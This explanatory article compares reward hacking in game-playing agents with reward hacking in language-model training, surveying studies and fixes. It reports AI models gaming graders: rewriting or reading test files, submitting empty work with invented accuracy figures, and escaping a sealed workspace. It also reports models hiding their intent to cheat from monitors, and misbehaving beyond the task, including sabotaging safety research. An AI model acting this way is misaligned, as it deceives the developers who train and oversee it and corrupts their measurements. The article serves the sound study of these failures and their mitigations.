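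Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a review that checked training data for reward hacking, lying, and reasoning in which the model mentions its grader. Anthropic found the model less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But an outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its sealed workspace to read files it was not meant to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, though it shows that removing answers from a task is not enough if the model can reach files outside the task.

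An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found two exploits in tests of its research ability, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of its system card. In one, it moved work outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In the other, it trained a forecasting program on the grader's own test data. Both happened in evaluations, so they don't show how often the model used such exploits in training.

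More recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That finding fits OpenAI's results but does not show which training changes were responsible.

### Amateur counterparts

Most of the developers' measures have a close amateur equivalent:

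| What developers do | Amateur counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove leaked solutions and block the network | Removing the Start button in Pokémon Red | Developers must find every route to the answer |
| Audit attempts during training | Watching replays | Language models do much of the checking |
| Give one grade per attempt | Paying once for progress | The model gets no reward along the way |
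| Give confirmed hacks zero reward, or end the attempt | Penalties for loops and repeated buttons | A hack counts as a failure, so there is no penalty to tune |
| Accept only the intended bug | Rewarding map coordinates instead of pixels | The grader checks one exact target |
| Build simulated software that resets before each attempt | Scripting the Pokémon Red environment | The software doesn't do part of the task for the model |
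| Restore test files or isolate the grader | None | A game agent normally can't edit its reward function |
| Train on corrected examples of hacking | None | Imitation taught Trackmania agents to drive, not to avoid an exploit |
| Search automatically for exploits before training | None | Amateurs usually find exploits after training |

Two amateur projects did something close to the last measure. The builders of DIAMBRA, the fighting-game platform, ran a do-nothing program against the scripted opponent, which tested one possible exploit without training. Yosh ran an automated search for oddities in a Trackmania road, but to make the car faster rather than to fix them.

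The gap exists because language models can find exploits faster than game agents can. A game agent usually discovers an exploit only after many hours of trial and error, so searching for one in advance would take about as long as training the agent. A language model can read a task's files, work out where an answer might be, and test the idea in minutes. It can also use examples of earlier cheating, which a new game agent can't do.

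### Did developers take fixes from hobbyists?

Xiaomi and Zhang et al. describe these fixes mainly as responses to exploits in their own early experiments. Neither credits a hobby project with any of them.

The nearest link is *While Claude Plays 10+ Hours of Pokemon Red*, a tutorial by Fang and Sankararaman that uses a language model playing Pokémon Red to explain what a reinforcement learning environment is. They credit Whidden's video with inspiring much of the work, but they used the game to teach the subject and did not borrow a reward fix.

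A developer could have learned something from a video or forum post without citing it. But the resemblance could also have arisen without borrowing, because the two groups face the same problem and use many of the same textbooks. OpenAI published the boat-race example in 2016, almost seven years before Whidden's video, after encountering the problem in its own game agents. The training methods are also related. Zhang and colleagues update their language models using parts of PPO, the algorithm behind many of the Pokémon Red agents.

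## Where do lessons from game agents fail for language models?

A game agent usually learns a single game from scratch. A language model starts reinforcement learning already trained on text, including a good deal about tests and how people cheat on them. Its developers later release it for tasks it never trained on. A fix that works in a game may therefore do less for a language model, or have side effects that no game agent would show.

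### Finding an exploit by reading

A language model can find an exploit by reading the files around its task. Thaman observed this in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, in which 13 models did data and programming tasks in a sealed workspace. One task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder's contents, noticed one of the grader's files, and copied the answers from it in two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction program. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the program, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Neither model was training on these tasks, so neither found its exploit through many rounds of trial and error.

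The benchmark also compares two models that share the same design and early training. DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of scored attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman calls this an association because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

With about 275 scored attempts per model, V3's rate amounts to roughly two exploits. Thaman also lists rates for four families of tasks, from 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 and from 12.1% to 15.8% for R1-Zero. Two exploits can't produce a rate above zero in all four families, so the overall gap is more reliable than the breakdown. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were trained with reinforcement learning among other methods, used no exploits on the standard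 tasks.

### A habit that carries over

An exploit in one game is normally useless in another. The Leech Seed trick in Pokémon Red doesn't work in Trackmania, so once a builder patches it, it can do no more harm. But a language model may keep looking for exploits even after its developers have removed the ones it learned from.

The research group EleutherAI tested this in *Investigating reward hacking* with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers wrote a faulty grader for each kind and put a hint in each problem description, often disguised as a log or an error message. They then fine-tuned several models, training them to imitate 371 example answers that covered 13 kinds of exploit, and tested them on the other 13.

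Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked for them. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Both models were equally able to hack, but only GPT-OSS had picked up a general tendency to do so.

EleutherAI had less success using reinforcement learning to teach models to hack. Smaller Qwen models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that a weak grader missed. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, as the choice between Squirtle and Bulbasaur did for the healing exploit.

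In *Countdown-Code*, the cheating changed form as it spread. The model has to combine a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to reach a target, such as 57. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit the file that contains the test. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained models to imitate 15,599 answers by OpenAI's o4-mini. These were all the answers that had passed the test, and about 1.2% of them had passed by cheating.

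Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. When it first imitated those few examples, its hacking rate after reinforcement learning exceeded 96%, and it almost always cheated by rewriting the test. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterward. Most of these solutions copied the visible answers into the program. The percentages are approximate because another language model did the counting, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

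The same study tested deleting the cheating examples, fewer than 200 of them, and repeating the training. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the arithmetic problems honestly, the best result of any fix tested. Most game builders would never need this fix, because an agent that starts with random button presses hasn't learned from any bad examples.

### Changes in conduct outside the task

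In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks with known exploits and put hints about the exploits in its prompt. Once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved badly on tasks unrelated to passing tests. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims.

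In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. By the end of training, it passed in one of these ways almost every time.

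Jose and Stastny then put the model in scenarios unrelated to coding. In one, it works as an assistant at a trading firm, learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and has an opportunity to invent a violation. They combined ten measures of bad conduct into a single score. The five runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and bad conduct rose at about the point in training when hacking began. Runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

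These experiments made hacking unusually easy to learn, because the models got hints and Llama could not earn the reward without hacking. The scenarios were also written to elicit misbehavior, and another language model judged the results. The effect in ordinary training could be much larger or smaller.

Even so, the result affects which exploits a developer can safely ignore. Whidden could reasonably have left the Magikarp purchases alone, but ignoring an equally minor exploit in a language model's training risks changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

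### Penalties and hidden intentions

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that, under stronger training pressure, a model can learn to hide its intention to cheat while still cheating. Game agents also get round penalties, for example by pacing in a circuit too wide for the loop detector, but anyone who watches the replay can see the circuit. A language model can keep the same behaviour and change only what it writes about it.

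A penalty is safer if it depends on what the model did rather than on its stated reasons. In *Countdown-Code*, a program can catch every hack by checking whether the model changed something it shouldn't have. Penalties based on the true outcome brought hacking below 20%, and honest performance continued to improve. Monitoring only the written reasoning would miss more hacks, since Thaman found that, among models that show their reasoning, 28% of exploits came with no explanation of the shortcut.

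### Giving the model permission

Language models also follow instructions, so developers can use a fix called inoculation prompting. They add a sentence to the training prompt that permits or requests the exploit, train the model as usual, and remove the sentence afterwards. A model that cheats when the prompt asks it to is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat when nobody has asked.

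*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen model on coding answers that all cheated, with one of four instructions added to the training prompts. One instruction asked for code that worked only on the test case provided. When tested without the instruction, the model solved more problems and cheated less than a model trained on the same answers with an ordinary prompt. With two of the four instructions, it did better than before the training, probably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

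The wording can matter a lot. In a separate experiment, Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users who were wrong. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

*Countdown-Code* applied the method to reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models hacked in nearly 100% of training attempts when the prompt described the loophole, and almost never when it didn't. Jose and Stastny got a related result when they told Llama that reward hacking counted as good behaviour in this case. The model still learned to hack, but it behaved about as well in the other scenarios as models that had never learned to. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

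This fix would be hard to copy in a game. Someone training a Trackmania agent could add a signal to its observations that means "drifting is allowed", then switch it off after training. But the agent would never have driven with the signal off, so it would not have learned to drive differently without it. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from its pretraining text what people usually want when they ask for a program.

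### Is permission a fix?

Giving the model permission to cheat doesn't change the grader, so the exploit still earns full reward and the model uses it more often during training. This can also slow learning of the real task, because the model has nothing to learn from a group of attempts that all cheat and pass. In *Countdown-Code*, honest performance fell early in training with inoculation and only partly recovered. Penalties and removing bad examples preserved it better.

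The protection also varies between studies. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained coding models with inoculation and measured hacking under four prompts. Average hacking rates ranged from 23% to 45%, and the rate was still 39% under a prompt meant to discourage hacking. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

Bad behaviour may also return when a prompt resembles the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues used inoculation while fine-tuning models on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The models behaved well on standard questions but badly when a prompt was similar in form to the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that telling a model "You write secure code" could bring back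 the bad behaviour. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when the models trained on their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in a more familiar remedy, mixing bad examples with good ones. After they trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but 22.3% were harmful when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. A new level was the useful test for CoinRun, but developers of language models also need to test prompts that look like the training tasks, because a hidden problem is most likely to appear there.

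Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults, then ran the same reinforcement learning. The model's answers about hacking were favourable, as intended. But after it learned to hack, its bad-conduct scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of models not trained on the documents. The model's answers about hacking were therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would affect its conduct.

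Inoculation is best seen as a way to stop reward hacking only from spreading beyond the training task. A developer who wants the model to get better at programming still has to repair the grader.

### An exploit that comes back

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that hacking can fade during training without any patch and then return. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. The models could also overwrite the tests, although the prompt did not suggest it.

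Training went through the same three phases in all five runs of each model:

1. For about 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests. Most failed, because the new tests still checked the answer and the model's own program couldn't pass them.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, but seldom succeeded.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, and this time replaced the checks with commands that simply printed a message. This worked, and hacking took over.

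A developer who looked only at step 20 might conclude that the models had given up cheating.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, although Llama still did. They also limited how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts, could contribute to each update. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. Whether a game agent farms a reward or finishes the level likewise depends on which earns more. These results suggest that developers should choose tasks the model can sometimes solve honestly.

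They then compared several fixes. Two used a "shortcut" signal, a pattern in the network's internal activity that tends to be stronger when the model is about to take a shortcut.

| Fix during training | Phi-4-mini: hacking rate | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking rate | Phi-4-mini: problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% |
| Suppress the shortcut signal as the model writes | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% |
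| Penalty from a second language model | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% |
| Reduce the reward when the signal is strong | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 1.9% | 15.2% |

Removing access to the tests, a form of environment hardening, worked better than any other fix. Wu and Tang acknowledge that it is also simpler. They left access open to study hacking, and the more complicated methods matter mainly for exploits that a developer can't find and remove.

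### What carries over

Despite these differences, hobbyists who train language models keep running into faults familiar from game projects. A grader measures only part of what the designer wants, and the model learns to get reward in the easiest way. Each attempt usually gets one grade, but the same grader scores thousands of attempts, so a trick that works once can earn reward many times.

An engineer at the software company nilenso met this problem while training a small model to write OCaml, a fairly uncommon programming language. *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO* (2026) describes several exploits. In one run, the model filled its answers with comments marking the beginning and end of the code. In another, it repeatedly produced badly formatted code blocks because a bug in the reward gave them the same partial score each time. The model was farming this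 partial score, as the boat did with its targets.

The engineer wanted to reward only programs that passed the tests, but too few passed for the model to learn much. The final reward gave partial credit for code that got through the early checks and penalised useless output. On 1,000 test problems, the trained model's code compiled in about seven of ten attempts, up from two of ten before training. nilenso doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the other changes. With partial credit, the model also often stuck to code that reliably earned a mediocre score. Intermediate rewards have the same trade-off in Pokémon Red.

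A project on school mathematics dealt with partial credit more directly. dunkeln (2026), in *SymPy-RLVR*, added together eight scores for things like correctness, format and depth of reasoning. A wrong answer that looked good could earn about 0.45 out of 1, and the model learned to write tidy wrong answers. In the next version, the value of the other scores depended on whether the answer was correct:

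- a wrong answer earned 0.1 plus up to 0.2 for quality;
- a correct answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for quality.

Under the new reward, the best wrong answer scored 0.3 and the worst correct one 0.6. Xiaomi multiplies its scores for a similar reason. After two stages of training, the model answered 36 of 100 test questions correctly, up from 22. No comparison run used the old reward, so the improvement may have come from the training in general.

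Yahid Basha's hackathon project shows the value of reading the output. *When my RL agent started writing about Star Wars* describes how Basha trained a model to handle technical support requests. One part of the reward was meant to favour concise answers, but a coding mistake meant it also rewarded answers of more than 400 characters. The training loss had gone flat and the rewards looked stable, but when Basha read a few answers, they were about the history of cinema, and the solution field was empty or filled with film trivia.

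Basha simplified the task and replaced the reward with six separate scores, reasoning that a model that cheated on one would lose points on the others. The film trivia stopped, but repairing the length rule alone might have been enough. The score for realistic confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.98, while the score for the solution barely moved, from 0.16 to 0.18. A model that is usually wrong can score well on realistic confidence by always reporting that it is unsure, which would be honest but wouldn't help an engineer decide which answers to trust. dunkeln's eight scores had not prevented hacking, so the number of scores seems to matter less than how the code combines them.

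### What amateurs can test now

Hobbyists no longer have to build these experiments from scratch. *Countdown-Code* includes a public environment, and none of its runs took more than 60 hours on two graphics cards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* provides two more environments in which a small Qwen model learns to hack. One lets the model overwrite tests, and the other partly rewards it for flattery in medical conversations. The project spent $7,909 on computing, according to its page on the funding site Manifund, where another researcher reports that the results replicate. Unsloth, which makes training software, offers a free notebook in which GPT-OSS 20B edits the function that times its code. The notebook also includes ways to prevent this.

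The cheapest useful experiment would compare two reward functions and keep everything else the same. In *Binary Beats Tiered*, tripathysagar did this on a Colab GPU with a very small model and school math problems. Rewarding only correct answers led to 35.9% accuracy, compared with 33.2% when the reward included partial credit. Having expected partial credit to encourage hacking, tripathysagar took the result as support for that view.

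But each reward was tested in only one run. When tripathysagar later trained three copies of the model with identical settings but different seeds, their accuracy ranged from 36.1% to 40.0%, a wider gap than the one between the two rewards' results. With that much variation, a hobbyist would need roughly ten to fifteen runs of each version to reliably detect a difference of 2.7 points. The experiment should also count how many wrong answers earned partial credit, since you can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model was hacking.

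dunkeln's two reward functions would suit this design well, because the exploit and the patch are both known. EleutherAI's held-out exploits would allow a second test, of whether a model that has stopped using one trick also stops using others. Both need runs that continue well after the exploit first fades, given what Wu and Tang found. Effects on conduct outside the task are harder to study at home. Jose and Stastny used a model with 70 billion parameters, about 45 times the size of the one in dunkeln's project, and a much smaller model might fail their scenarios simply because it can't follow them.
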